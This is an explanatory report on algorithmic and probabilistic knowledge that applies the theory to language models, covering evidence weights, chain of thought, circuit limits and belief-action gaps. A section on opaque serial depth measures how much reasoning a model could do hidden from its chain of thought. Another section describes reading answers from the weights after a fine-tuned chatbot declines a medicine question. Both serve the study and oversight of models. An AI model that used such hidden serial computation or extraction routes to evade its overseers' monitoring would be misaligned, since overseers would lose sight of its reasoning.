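Any agent that is not omniscient must therefore, at some point, know the premises of a trivial step but not its conclusion. Soysal accepts this and places the constraints on the agent's algorithm, where they can account for time. If a competent agent would answer "Yes" to *p* within time *i* and to *q* within time *j*, it would answer "Yes" to "*p* and *q*" within *i* + *j* + *k*, where *k* is small. Suppose the threshold is three seconds, *p* and *q* take two seconds each, and combining them takes one. The agent knows *p* and knows *q*, but it may need five seconds for "*p* and *q*", and then it does not know the conjunction. So the second line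 of the collapse argument can fail, because a conclusion that is easy to reach from what the agent knows may not be easy to reach when the time needed to produce the premises is included.

Other constraints set no time limit. For example, if a competent agent would eventually affirm *p* and would eventually affirm *q*, it would eventually affirm "*p* and *q*". It also affirms "not *p*" exactly when it denies *p*. If we added such a constraint for every rule of proof, the collapse argument would succeed for eventual answers. This would do no harm, because an answer that arrives after the threshold does not count as knowledge.

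Soysal proposes that competent agents should know some things without delay. One constraint requires an agent to answer "Yes" quickly to basic logical truths, such as "if *p* then *p*". Another requires an agent to affirm each part of a conjunction at least as fast as the whole, so that anyone who believes "*p* and *q*" also believes *p*. This second constraint rules out some of the odd agents that the 1994 definition permits, and it cannot lead to omniscience by itself because it only takes the agent from a statement to its parts. Soysal is less sure that it is true of people, who may judge a conjunction faster than one of its parts if the whole description sounds more typical.

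Bjerring and Skipper's own solution is to count steps of proof. In their model, a competent agent can come to believe a trivial consequence in a few steps. Suppose someone believes that it is raining and that rain makes the streets wet, and could say at once that the streets are wet. Soysal objects that this person already believes the streets are wet. The number of steps is also a poor guide to difficulty. A person may remember the result of a very long proof, or fail to find a three-step proof because there are so many possible first steps. A threshold on the agent's own computing time handles both cases correctly, but we can't use it to make predictions until somebody specifies the algorithm and its speed.

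### Algorithms that toss coins

An algorithm that gives a wrong "Yes" even once in a billion runs fails the soundness condition, as does one that always answers "Yes". *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) extends the framework to algorithms that make random choices and are sometimes wrong.

Random choices are a problem for the definition of X even before we consider errors. If an algorithm may answer "Yes" on one run and "No" on the next, given the same question and data, the definition no longer settles whether the agent has algorithmic knowledge. Halpern and Pucella solve this by treating the outcomes of the coin tosses as another input. Once the sequence of heads and tails is fixed, the algorithm is deterministic, and X*p* is either true or false. The probability that X*p* holds in a given state is then the total probability of the sequences that lead to "Yes".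 A language model that samples its tokens fits this description, with random draws in place of coin tosses.

The agent does not know in advance how the coins will land, so K*p* now requires *p* to be true for every sequence of coin tosses, in every state the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. One of the 1994 laws therefore fails. An agent whose algorithm answers "Yes" on this run no longer implicitly knows that it does, because another sequence might have led to "No".

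A randomised algorithm can still be sound. Eve, the eavesdropper who extracts messages by fixed rules, might also guess some keys at random. A correct guess lets her read the message and a wrong one reveals nothing, so she never wrongly concludes that she has it. Halpern and Pucella prove that her chance of success is below 1 − e<sup>−2*rf*</sup>, where *r* is the number of guesses and *f* is the fraction of all possible keys that appear in the messages she has intercepted. This holds if *f* is less than one half and she isn't already certain to succeed without guessing. With a billion guesses at a single key out of 2<sup>128</sup>, her chance is less than 1 in 10<sup>29</sup>.

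### How much a "Yes" is worth

Bob has a coin that is either fair or double-headed, and he can't examine it. When someone asks whether it is double-headed, he has it tossed and answers "Yes" if it lands heads and "No" if it lands tails. If the coin is double-headed, he always says "Yes". If it is fair, he wrongly says "Yes" half the time, so his algorithm is not sound. Bob would like to know the probability that the coin is double-headed, given that his algorithm said "Yes". To compute this by Bayes' rule, he would need a prior, meaning a probability, before any toss, that the coin is double-headed, but the example doesn't give one.

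Halpern and Pucella therefore measure something that needs no prior. They use a definition from Glenn Shafer (1982) and Peter Walley (1987), which compares how strongly each hypothesis predicts the answer. The weight of evidence that a "Yes" gives to *p* is

> w = P("Yes" if *p* is true) ÷ [P("Yes" if *p* is true) + P("Yes" if *p* is false)]

With more than two hypotheses, the denominator adds up the probabilities for all of them. A weight of 1 means the answer could not have occurred if *p* were false, and a weight of 0 means it could not have occurred if *p* were true. For Bob, one "Yes" has weight 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2) = 2/3 in favour of a double-headed coin. A "No" has weight 0, because a double-headed coin never lands tails.

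Bob can improve his algorithm by tossing the coin *k* times and answering "Yes" only if every toss lands heads. A fair coin lands heads every time with probability 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, so the weight of a "Yes" becomes 1/(1 + 2<sup>−*k*</sup>). For ten tosses, the weight is about 0.999.

In some cases the probability of a "Yes" also depends on facts other than whether *p* is true. Halpern and Pucella describe a robot whose sensor gives the correct distance to a wall half the time, and reads one unit too short or one unit too long a quarter of the time each. Here *p* is "the wall is at most 10 units away", and the robot answers "Yes" if the reading is 10 or less. The probability of a "Yes" is 1 if the wall is at most 9 units away, 3/4 at 10 units, 1/4 at 11, and zero beyond that. The weight of a "Yes" therefore depends on which distance where *p* is true we compare with which distance where it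 is false. The lowest weight is 3/4, from comparing 10 with 11, and the highest is 1. Halpern and Pucella use these lower and upper weights when there is no single weight.

### Testing a number that the agent already has

Testing for primes works much like tossing Bob's coin. Michael Rabin's 1980 test picks a random number *a* smaller than the number *n* and runs a quick calculation on the two numbers. The calculation never identifies a prime as composite (not prime), and it identifies a composite *n* for at least half of the possible choices of *a*. The algorithm answers "No" if the calculation shows that *n* is composite and "Yes" otherwise. A "No" is therefore conclusive, and a "Yes" has a weight of at least 2/3. The exact weight depends on how many choices of *a* show that a given number is composite, which the user is unlikely to know. Repeating the test with new random choices raises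 the weight, as further tosses do for Bob.

So far the agent has not known *n*, so it could be either prime or composite. But someone who tests a number normally knows which number it is. If Ola's state contains 6,299, that number is prime in every possible world compatible with her state. There is no rival hypothesis, so a "Yes" receives weight 1 after a single round of the test. If her state contains 6,303, which is 3 times 2,101, a mistaken "Yes" receives weight 0. The weights are correct, but only because the model's possible worlds already fix which numbers are prime. The algorithm contributes nothing, so the definition of evidence brings back logical omniscience.

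Halpern and Pucella fix this by adding impossible worlds. For each number *n*, Ola considers one world in which *n* is prime and many in which it is composite, one for each count of exposing choices above *n*/2. She can rule out smaller counts because she knows that at least half of the choices expose a composite. Most of these worlds violate arithmetic, but they represent what she has not yet worked out. A "Yes" then again has a weight of at least 2/3, whichever number she holds, and a "No" has weight 0.

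### Reliable algorithms

To state how good a fallible algorithm is, Halpern and Pucella use two numbers between 0 and 1. An algorithm is (α, β)-reliable for *p* if:

- in every state where *p* is true, it answers "Yes" with probability at least α;
- in every state where *p* is false, it answers "Yes" with probability at most β.

Suppose such an algorithm always answers "Yes" or "No" to *p*. If it answers "Yes", and the agent does not implicitly know that *p* is false, the weight of evidence for *p* is at least α/(α + β). If it answers "No", and the agent does not implicitly know that *p* is true, the weight for *p* is at most (1 − α)/(2 − α − β). (Halpern and Pucella treat division by zero separately.) The first formula describes the worst case, in which the algorithm answers "Yes" as rarely as the definition allows when *p* is true and as often as it allows when *p* is false. Without impossible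 worlds, an agent that holds a number such as 6,303 implicitly knows that it is composite, so the condition for a "Yes" fails and the guarantee does not apply.

The table gives the results for the two examples and for two standard classes of fast randomised algorithm, RP and BPP. RP algorithms never return "Yes" for a false statement but may return "No" for a true one. BPP algorithms can make both kinds of error.

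| Algorithm | α | β | Weight for *p* after "Yes" | Weight for *p* after "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One toss of Bob's coin (*p*: it is double-headed) | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| One round of Rabin's test (*p*: the number is prime) | 1 | 1/2 | At least 2/3 | 0 |
| RP | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | At most 1/3 |
| BPP | 3/4 | 1/4 | At least 3/4 | At most 1/4 |

An algorithm's reliability for *p* implies nothing about its reliability for "not *p*", because the two are different inputs. The algorithm may answer "Yes" to both, in which case strong evidence for one does not mean weak evidence for the other. But if it answers "not *p*" by reversing its answer to *p*, and it is (α, β)-reliable for *p*, then it is (1 − β, 1 − α)-reliable for "not *p*". With this rule, Bob's algorithm is (1/2, 0)-reliable for "the coin is fair", so it detects a fair coin half the time and never reports one by mistake.

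Both bounds are demanding because they have to hold in every state. A program that classifies every number correctly except 6,303, which it always calls prime, has a β of 1 for "the number is prime", because there is a state in which it is certain to give a wrong "Yes". Running it again does not help, because it repeats the mistake. Repetition helps with Rabin's test because each run makes a fresh random choice, and for every composite number at least half of the choices show that it is composite.

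### Why evidence is not probability

A "Yes" with a weight of 0.82 can have far less than an 82% chance of being right. Suppose an algorithm returns "Yes" for 90% of the true statements in a large collection and 20% of the false ones. For a statement drawn at random, a "Yes" has weight 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. If the collection has 10,000 statements and only 1% are true, the algorithm returns "Yes" for 90 of the 100 true statements and 1,980 of the 9,900 false ones. Only 90 of those 2,070 "Yes" answers, or about 4%, are right.

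The weight can be combined with a prior to give the probability after the answer. If the weight is *w* and the prior is *b*, this probability is

> *wb* ÷ [*wb* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *b*)]

The result equals the weight if the prior is one half, and an algorithm with a weight of 0.82 leaves an 82% chance that the statement is true only at that prior. Halpern and Pucella's *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* gives an extreme example. Someone draws a coin at random from a barrel of a billion fair coins and one double-headed coin, and it lands heads 20 times in a row. The weight in favour of the double-headed coin is above 0.999999, but the probability that the coin is double-headed is only about 0.1%. Ten more heads would raise this probability to about 52%.

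Weights also can't be added the way probabilities can. In *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*, Halpern and Pucella imagine that Bob's coin is fair and that Alice's is either double-headed or lands heads three times in four. Someone tosses one of the coins and it lands heads. If we treat this as three hypotheses, the weights are 4/9 for Alice's double-headed coin, 3/9 for her biased coin and 2/9 for Bob's. Adding the first two gives 7/9 for "the coin is Alice's". But if Alice's coin were known to be double-headed, the weight would be only 2/3, and the evidence shouldn't be stronger when her coin may be less likely to land heads. Halpern and Pucella instead compare each of Alice's possible coins with Bob's separately, which gives a range of weights from 3/5 to 2/3.

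A user without a prior can still work out which priors would justify acting on a "Yes". In Halpern and Pucella's example, a "Yes" from a (0.999, 0.001)-reliable algorithm makes a statement at least 90% likely to be true if its prior probability was at least 1%. To reach the same 90% with the algorithm that accepts 90% of truths and 20% of falsehoods, the prior would have to be at least two thirds.

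## What counts as the data and what as the algorithm in a language model?

Soundness, time limits and reliability are properties of a knowledge algorithm A that works on local data ℓ. To apply them to a language model, we must first decide which part of the model is A and which is ℓ. Halpern and colleagues leave this choice to the modeller, and none of their examples is a language model. The two divisions compared here are original to this report.

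In the prompt-as-data split, ℓ is the prompt text. A is everything that turns this text into an answer, which includes the weights and the decoding rule that picks each next token from the model's probabilities. In the weights-as-data split, ℓ contains both the prompt and the weights, and A is a separate procedure that queries the model. This procedure might sample a hundred answers and return the most common one, compare the probabilities of two sentences, or run a probe on the model's internal states.

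| | Prompt-as-data split | Weights-as-data split |
|---|---|---|
| Local data (ℓ) | The prompt | The weights and the prompt |
| Knowledge algorithm (A) | The weights and the decoding rule | A procedure that queries the model |
| What fine-tuning changes | The algorithm | The data |
| A fact learned in training belongs to | "Knowing how" | "Knowing that" |

A company about to release a chatbot wants to know what the chatbot will tell customers, so treating the prompt as the data suits its purpose. An auditor with a copy of the weights may want to know what anyone could get out of them. In that case the weights are more like a database, and treating them as the data fits better.

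Under either split, the tester has to separate the statement from the data, because a prompt usually contains both. In "The school has 6,299 students. Is that number prime?", the first sentence is data and the second asks the algorithm to judge a statement. The tester also has to translate the reply, because a chatbot's "no" usually means that the statement is false, while "No" in the 1994 definition means only that the agent does not know it to be true. Since X depends only on "Yes", the tester can count any clear affirmation as "Yes" and everything else as "?".

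### The same K, a different X

Moving the weights from the algorithm A to the data ℓ does not change what the agent implicitly knows. Implicit knowledge, K, depends on the agent's whole local state, which includes both A and ℓ, so the agent can tell the same points apart under either split.

This assumes that the decoding rule and querying procedure are the same in every run, so neither carries information about the world. If the querying procedure consulted an encyclopaedia whose text varied with the facts, the encyclopaedia would add information to the agent's state, and K could grow.

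X does change, because it depends on what A does with ℓ. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* mentions that a fine-tuned model may refuse a question it could have answered before fine-tuning. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to decline questions about medicines, and a user asks whether a certain drug thins the blood. The chatbot declines, so under the prompt-as-data split, the answer is "?" and X does not hold.

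*Cognitive Training for Language Models* also describes a procedure that could get an answer from the same weights. It compares the probability of a statement after the words "The following statement is true" with its probability after "The following statement is false". If the statement is more probable after the first, the procedure answers "Yes". Under the weights-as-data split, X may therefore hold for the statement about the drug, even though the weights and the question have not changed. The procedure can also be wrong, in which case X is a mistaken belief.

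### Two test cases: 8,633 and Paris

Every agent implicitly knows that 8,633 is 89 × 97, as it does every truth of arithmetic. This includes a model with random weights that produces only gibberish, so K doesn't help us compare models on this question.

Whether a model can find the factors of 8,633 depends on how many tokens it can write before answering. A model that writes out trial divisions by each prime in turn will succeed at the 24th prime, 89. It may do this easily with a few hundred tokens but fail if it has to answer at once. The wording of the question also matters. Confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication, so a model may answer "Yes" when asked if the equation is true and still be unable to find the factors itself. To test whether it can find them, a tester has to keep them out of the prompt.

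"Paris is the capital of France" is true in some possible worlds and false in others, so here K can fail. Suppose the prompt contains only the question. K then holds if Paris is the capital in every run that produces exactly these weights, and the modeller decides which runs to admit:

- The modeller may admit only runs in which the training text is accurate and names the French capital many times. If the capital were Lyon, the text would be different and so, almost certainly, would the weights. K holds.
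- The modeller may also admit a run in which the capital is Lyon but all the training text wrongly says Paris. Training on the same text in the same way produces the same weights, so K fails.
- The modeller may admit a run in which France moves its capital after training has ended. The weights stay the same, so K fails here too.

The model answers "Paris" in all of these runs. Examining the weights more closely won't help the modeller choose between them, because the weights are identical.

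When K does hold for facts of this kind, it holds for too many. Suppose the training text is always accurate, and only one sentence in it gives the year a village rebuilt its bridge. A different year would have changed the text slightly, and probably at least the last digits of some weights. If no admitted run with another year leads to exactly the same weights, the model implicitly knows the year, even if no procedure that anyone could carry out would recover it.

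### A gap that someone can test

K is a ceiling on X for any sound algorithm, but for a language model this ceiling is too generous to be useful. The difference between K and X includes every theorem of arithmetic that the model cannot work out, and perhaps the year of the village bridge, and no test could measure it. A test needs a lower ceiling, set by a procedure that someone can actually run. The following definition, which is also this reference's own, provides one:

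The testable gap is the set of statements that a reference procedure gets right but the same model, with its ordinary budget, does not.

A tester using the definition must specify four things: the model, a set of statements or questions with known answers, the ordinary budget and the reference procedure. Under the ordinary budget, the model might have to give the factors of 8,633 immediately, while the reference procedure lets it write 2,000 tokens first. If the model finds the factors only with the 2,000 tokens, the question belongs to the gap. If it fails both times, the question does not belong to the gap, although it might with a stronger reference procedure.

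The ordinary budget has to include the decoding rule, because the same model may answer differently when it samples than when it always takes the most probable token. With sampling, "gets right" also needs a threshold, such as nine correct answers out of ten.

The reference procedure has to get its answers from the model. A program that ignores the model and does the 24 divisions itself would seem to find the factors of 8,633 in any weights, even random ones. One safeguard is to run the procedure on a model with random weights and discard every question the procedure still answers correctly.

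### The nearest published proposal

The mathematician Clément Hongler and co-authors have come closest to this definition. They distinguish explicit knowledge (what a model answers by generating text within a budget) from implicit knowledge (what an algorithm can compute from the model's probabilities). In the terms used here, both are forms of algorithmic knowledge. For explicit knowledge, the prompt is the data, and for implicit knowledge, the weights are the data and the procedure can read the model's probabilities.

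*Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (2025) sets no limit on the algorithm that extracts implicit knowledge. Its example of 3-colouring a graph shows how much this allows. 3-colouring means giving each point in the graph one of three colours so that no two connected points match. If a model can recognise a correct colouring, an algorithm could go through every possible colouring and have the model check each one, so finding a colouring counts as part of the model's implicit knowledge. A graph with 100 points has about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> colourings to try. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves this problem efficiently for all graphs. That conjecture was still open in December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

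In 2026 Hongler and co-authors gave the extracting algorithm a fixed budget as well, which excludes the search through colourings. The budget does not exclude factoring 8,633, which a small program can do without the model, so the rule that answers must come from the model is still needed.

They also argue that an algorithm that can read probabilities has access to information that sampling cannot provide in practice. If a model gives a continuation *x* probability P(*x*), seeing *x* once takes about 1/P(*x*) samples. Suppose *x* is 40 tokens long and each token has probability one half, given those before it. Then P(*x*) is 2<sup>−40</sup>, so seeing *x* once would take about a trillion samples, and estimating its probability to within 10% would take about a hundred times as many. An algorithm that can read the probabilities can compute P(*x*) by running one forward pass over the text and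 multiplying 40 numbers.

The argument is correct, but it is about the model's own probabilities, and most questions people ask a model are about something else. A tester can find out whether a model can name the capital of France by asking for a one-word answer and sampling a few times. Direct access to the probabilities matters more for procedures such as the true-or-false comparison above, which uses those of whole sentences.

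### What one forward pass can compute

The ordinary budget is smallest when the model has to answer in a single forward pass. Mathematical results show that what it can do in that case is limited, however well its developers have trained it.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token, using the lists that the layer below computed for that token and the tokens before it. A longer prompt means more lists to compute in parallel, but not more layers. If each step of a task needs the result of the previous step, a long enough input will require more steps than the layers can handle.

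Theorists make this precise by comparing the network with a circuit of simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length *n*. The gates can have any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

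Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that earlier work had shown that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. This result applies to transformers with a fixed number of layers and an internal precision of about log *n* bits, however the model was trained.

Following a list of rotations is probably outside TC<sup>0</sup>. An icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, can be turned in 60 ways that leave it looking the same. Given *n* such turns in order, the task is to name the single turn equivalent to them all. This problem is among the hardest in the class NC<sup>1</sup>, so constant-depth circuits can solve it only if TC<sup>0</sup> = NC<sup>1</sup>. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 an AI-written proof separated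 two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, but Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional classes, which include TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup>.

These results all concern inputs of growing length, so they don't settle what a network can compute for a single question. The 24 trial divisions for 8,633 don't depend on one another, so a network could in principle do them in parallel in one pass. We can only find out whether a given model's weights do anything like this by measuring.

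### What a chain of thought adds

When a model writes a token and reads it back, a result from the last layer becomes input for the first. Merrill and Sabharwal prove how much this adds, depending on how many tokens the model may write before it answers:

| Tokens before the answer | What transformers can solve | Unproved assumption behind the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> | They cannot follow every step-by-step process with finitely many states, if TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ NC<sup>1</sup> |
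| About log *n* | Only problems in L, which need memory of about log *n* bits | They cannot always tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way links, if L ≠ NL |
| About *n* | Every step-by-step process with finitely many states, and nothing that needs memory much larger than *n* | This is a gain over no tokens if TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ NC<sup>1</sup> |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P, which computers can solve in polynomial time | This is a gain over no tokens if TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ P |

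To show what a chain makes possible, they construct a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, at a rate of one machine step per token. The construction makes three assumptions about the architecture, besides precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length:

- Each attention head, the part of a layer that gathers information from other tokens, divides its attention equally among the tokens it selects and ignores the rest.
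- A token's position can draw on earlier positions but not on itself.
- Each layer can rescale a selected part of its input, whereas a standard transformer rescales the whole.

The limits on what transformers can do hold with or without these three assumptions. Precision that grows with the input is also unrealistic, since real models store numbers in a fixed number of bits. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports a result by Li and colleagues that transformers with finite precision and a constant number of layers can still solve inherently serial problems when they use a chain of thought.

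Some methods need more than a polynomial number of tokens. Trial division of a 20-digit number can require dividing by all of the about 455 million primes up to 10 billion, and the number of divisions grows exponentially with the number of digits. Trial division can therefore find the factors of 8,633 in a short chain of thought, but it is impractical for numbers a few times as long.

The Turing machine construction proves that suitable weights exist, but it does not prove that training will find them. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, start from a trained transformer and ask what it can do without the content of its chain. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach on it. They prove that replacing the model's chain with text that does not depend on it, such as a row of dots, leaves the model's accuracy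 no higher than the ceiling. Producing the dots and running one final forward pass together take a constant number of steps, so a constant-depth circuit could do the same. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and log *n* precision, and such a circuit must also be able to compute the replacement text.

For the 60 rotations, He and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on long inputs at 1/60, the same as guessing. This limit again assumes TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ NC<sup>1</sup>, since otherwise a constant-depth circuit would solve every case. They trained small four-layer transformers to write down the combined rotation after each turn, which were right every time on lists of up to 128 rotations. When they replaced the chains, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing.

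Models trained without a chain could follow only about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. A network can follow more rotations than it has layers because it can combine neighbouring rotations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Seven such rounds are enough for 128 rotations, but longer lists need more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed.

Two of their findings show that trained models can do worse than the theorems allow. For a related task with a different set of 60 operations, a constant-depth circuit can find every answer, but models without a chain got only a quarter of the long cases right, because they had not learned the circuit. Models that learned to write down only every second result, or fewer, did no better than guessing on the icosahedron's rotations. A chain that skips a fixed share of the results still grows with the input,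 so the theorems do not explain this failure.

A token count alone is not enough to set a computation budget. A hundred dots let the network do more computations in parallel, whereas a hundred tokens chosen by the model let it take a hundred steps in sequence.

### Measuring the steps between tokens

In the theory above, a network with ten layers and one with ten thousand both have constant depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) compares real models by their opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest sequence of operations a model can carry out without passing through something people can interpret, such as a written token. The aim is to find out how much reasoning a model could do without showing it in its chain of thought. Opaque serial depth also measures how much serial work a budget of "no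 written reasoning" allows.

The count breaks the network down into operations on at most two numbers. Pairs of numbers can be added at the same time, so adding *k* numbers takes about log<sub>2</sub> *k* steps. A unit that multiplies four inputs by weights (one step), adds the products (two steps) and applies a simple function to the sum (one step) has depth 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied this count to Google's Gemma 3 models and found depths of at most 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. Longer prompts add little depth. For the largest model, going from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens raises the figure from 11,522 to 11,662.

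These figures are upper bounds, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function and finding the shallowest is generally intractable. They also measure the serial work the architecture allows, which may be much more than a trained model uses.

The figures depend heavily on what counts as interpretable. Some experimental models feed their internal states back into the network in place of tokens, so the depths of all the passes add up. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding such cases before training starts. Tokens count as a break in the hidden computation if the model first learned to produce them by imitating text or other material that people can understand, and if nobody has since added new kinds of output or modified the model to read the tokens as a different kind of data. They still count if later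 training happens to make the chain of thought illegible.

For a standard transformer with *L* layers, lists of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens, they estimate the depth as

> *L* × (4 log<sub>2</sub> *d* + log<sub>2</sub> *S* + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 50 layers, lists of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 50 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,100. If it runs its layers twice before producing each token, as a "looped" transformer does, the depth is about 8,200. If it feeds its internal states back for 1,000 steps, the depth is about 4.1 million. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source model with a chain of thought whose depth exceeds 17,000.

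A text diffusion model is a harder case because it drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives Google's DiffusionGemma a depth of at most 23,571 if its intermediate drafts count as interpretable, and at most 608,016 if they do not. The bound for the corresponding ordinary Gemma model is 21,235.

A budget of "one forward pass" or "no written reasoning" can therefore allow very different amounts of serial work in different models, so a test that compares models should report their depth along with the budget. This is difficult for closed models because their depths are not public. According to Sheffield and colleagues, though, OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

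## Does a correct answer within a budget amount to knowledge?

Suppose a model gives the right answer within a budget that a tester has fixed. By Soysal's minimal definition, the model knows the answer, because its algorithm affirmed a true statement in time. Some philosophers would object that this definition excludes knowledge that people can't put into words. Others would object that it includes lucky guesses, or that knowledge depends on what happens inside the model and not on its answers.

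### Knowing without being able to say

In the 1994 definition, the algorithm receives a sentence and returns a verbal answer. Stalnaker's outfielder, who runs to the right spot but can't say where the ball will land, would fail any test that requires such an answer.

Soysal replies by widening what counts as an answer to include behaviour. "Yes" to *p* is behaviour that would tend to satisfy the agent's desires if *p* and the agent's other beliefs were true. "No" is behaviour that would tend to satisfy them if *p* were not true, and "?" is behaviour that would do so either way. The outfielder wants to catch the ball, and running to a spot achieves this only if the ball comes down there, so his run counts as a "Yes" to "the ball will land there".

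The reply works only if the model includes impossible worlds. With possible worlds alone, any behaviour that suits a school with 6,299 students also suits a school with a prime number of students, so Ola would believe the number is prime just because she orders the right amount of school gear. In an impossible world, the school can have 6,299 students without that number being prime, so her orders no longer imply that she believes it is prime.

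A tester can read a language model's behaviour in this way only if they know what the model is trying to achieve. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall. Walking into a wall leaves the agent where it was, so it does nothing to complete the task. The model therefore knew about the wall if we judge by its answers, but not if we judge by its behaviour.

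Okcu and colleagues measured such mismatches over 3,194 moves. They inferred what the model valued from its moves, then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given what probes read from the model's internal states. The average loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268 when the model reasoned before moving. However, the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves without reasoning and 45% with it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. A move that seems to conflict with the model's beliefs may therefore only show that the inferred values are wrong.

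The tester can also misread a model's output. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compares AI agents' stated decisions with their actions. When a program searched the agents' free text for the decision, it found about ten times as many mismatches as when the agents marked the decision with a tag. When the decisions were tagged, two models acted against them in 0.7% and 1.8% of cases.

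People can also act correctly and answer wrongly. Elga and Rayo (2019) point out in *Fragmentation and information access* that a cyclist typically starts a right turn by steering left, but most cyclists who explain how to turn say the opposite. Similarly, a model might avoid a certain bug in every program it writes and still answer a question about it incorrectly. Soysal's wider reading does not settle what the cyclist believes, because explaining is also behaviour, and the cyclist's explanation amounts to a "No" while her steering amounts to a "Yes".

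### One row for each way of asking

Elga and Rayo describe such people with an access table. Each row pairs a condition, such as a kind of question or task, with the information that the person can use immediately in that condition. Their main example is Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H:

| Condition | Information Jack can use |
|---|---|
| Someone gives him a name and asks for the apartment | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
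| Someone gives him an apartment number and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

Jack can redirect a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden, but he can't call out her name at the door of 23-H. We wouldn't expect this difference if we said only that he believes, or doesn't believe, that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H. Elga and Rayo conclude that any adequate description has to mention the conditions under which he can use the information. They compare Jack's memory to a phone book. A book sorted by number contains the same listings as one sorted by name, but only the first lets you quickly find whose number you have.

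A yes-or-no test would not reveal Jack's problem. Asked whether the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, he would presumably say "Yes", because the question contains the name. Under the 1994 definition, he would then have algorithmic knowledge of the statement, even though the second row of his table is empty. As with the factors of 8,633, a tester has to leave the name out of the question so that Jack has to produce it.

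A language model's answers can similarly change with the wording of the prompt. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". This is odder than Jack's case because the model's two prompts supply the same information and ask for the same thing, while Jack's two questions start from different information.

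Elga and Rayo want the table's rows to be fine enough to account for as much of the person's behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description. If every wording had its own row, the table would be a list of past outputs and would not help anyone predict the next one. For a model, suitable rows might be "completes a sentence", "picks from a list" and "answers after reasoning", and the tester would try many wordings in each.

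Two recent papers build such conditions into their definitions. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a word is available but not accessible if a model can't produce it on demand but recognises it and can produce it after a small hint about its form. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a fact is accessible if the model gives an accepted answer under a specified question, conversation history, serving set-up and grading rule. In the paper's experiment, a model is pressed to accept a false answer over up to four messages. Each later test starts from the same history, so no test influences another. One test repeats the question in a fresh conversation, and another rewords it.

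The most capable models are more consistent than the Hamburg example suggests. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. They asked about each case in 16 ways, including asking for a probability, a decision or a bet. They inferred the model's degree of belief, a single number, from some of the replies and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

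This is good evidence that a strong model's answers and decisions about a case can come from something like a single belief. But every prompt contained the details of the case, so the experiment did not test whether a model can recall a fact from its weights under 16 different wordings. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs change as it reasons, so a belief may belong to one conversation rather than to the model as a whole.

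Elga and Rayo would say that someone believes a thing only if the person's table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with that belief. For them, one row containing the belief is not enough. Their example is a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. Calling her confused is accurate, but it would be equally accurate for a second witness who picks beardless men and describes bearded ones, and only the table distinguishes the two. If a model's answers vary in this way, a tester should report the rows instead of a single verdict.

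An access table records where information is usable but doesn't explain why. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, imagines making a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. Someone could explain the danger step by step without telling him anything he didn't know, so Schwarz calls his problem one of access, not ignorance. He objects to impossible worlds because he can't say what a situation in which his move was safe would be like. He also objects that existing models of divided minds don't explain why someone can put together two or three facts but not seven or eight. An algorithm with a budget might explain this, since combining eight facts usually takes more computation than combining three.

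### Guesses and lookup tables

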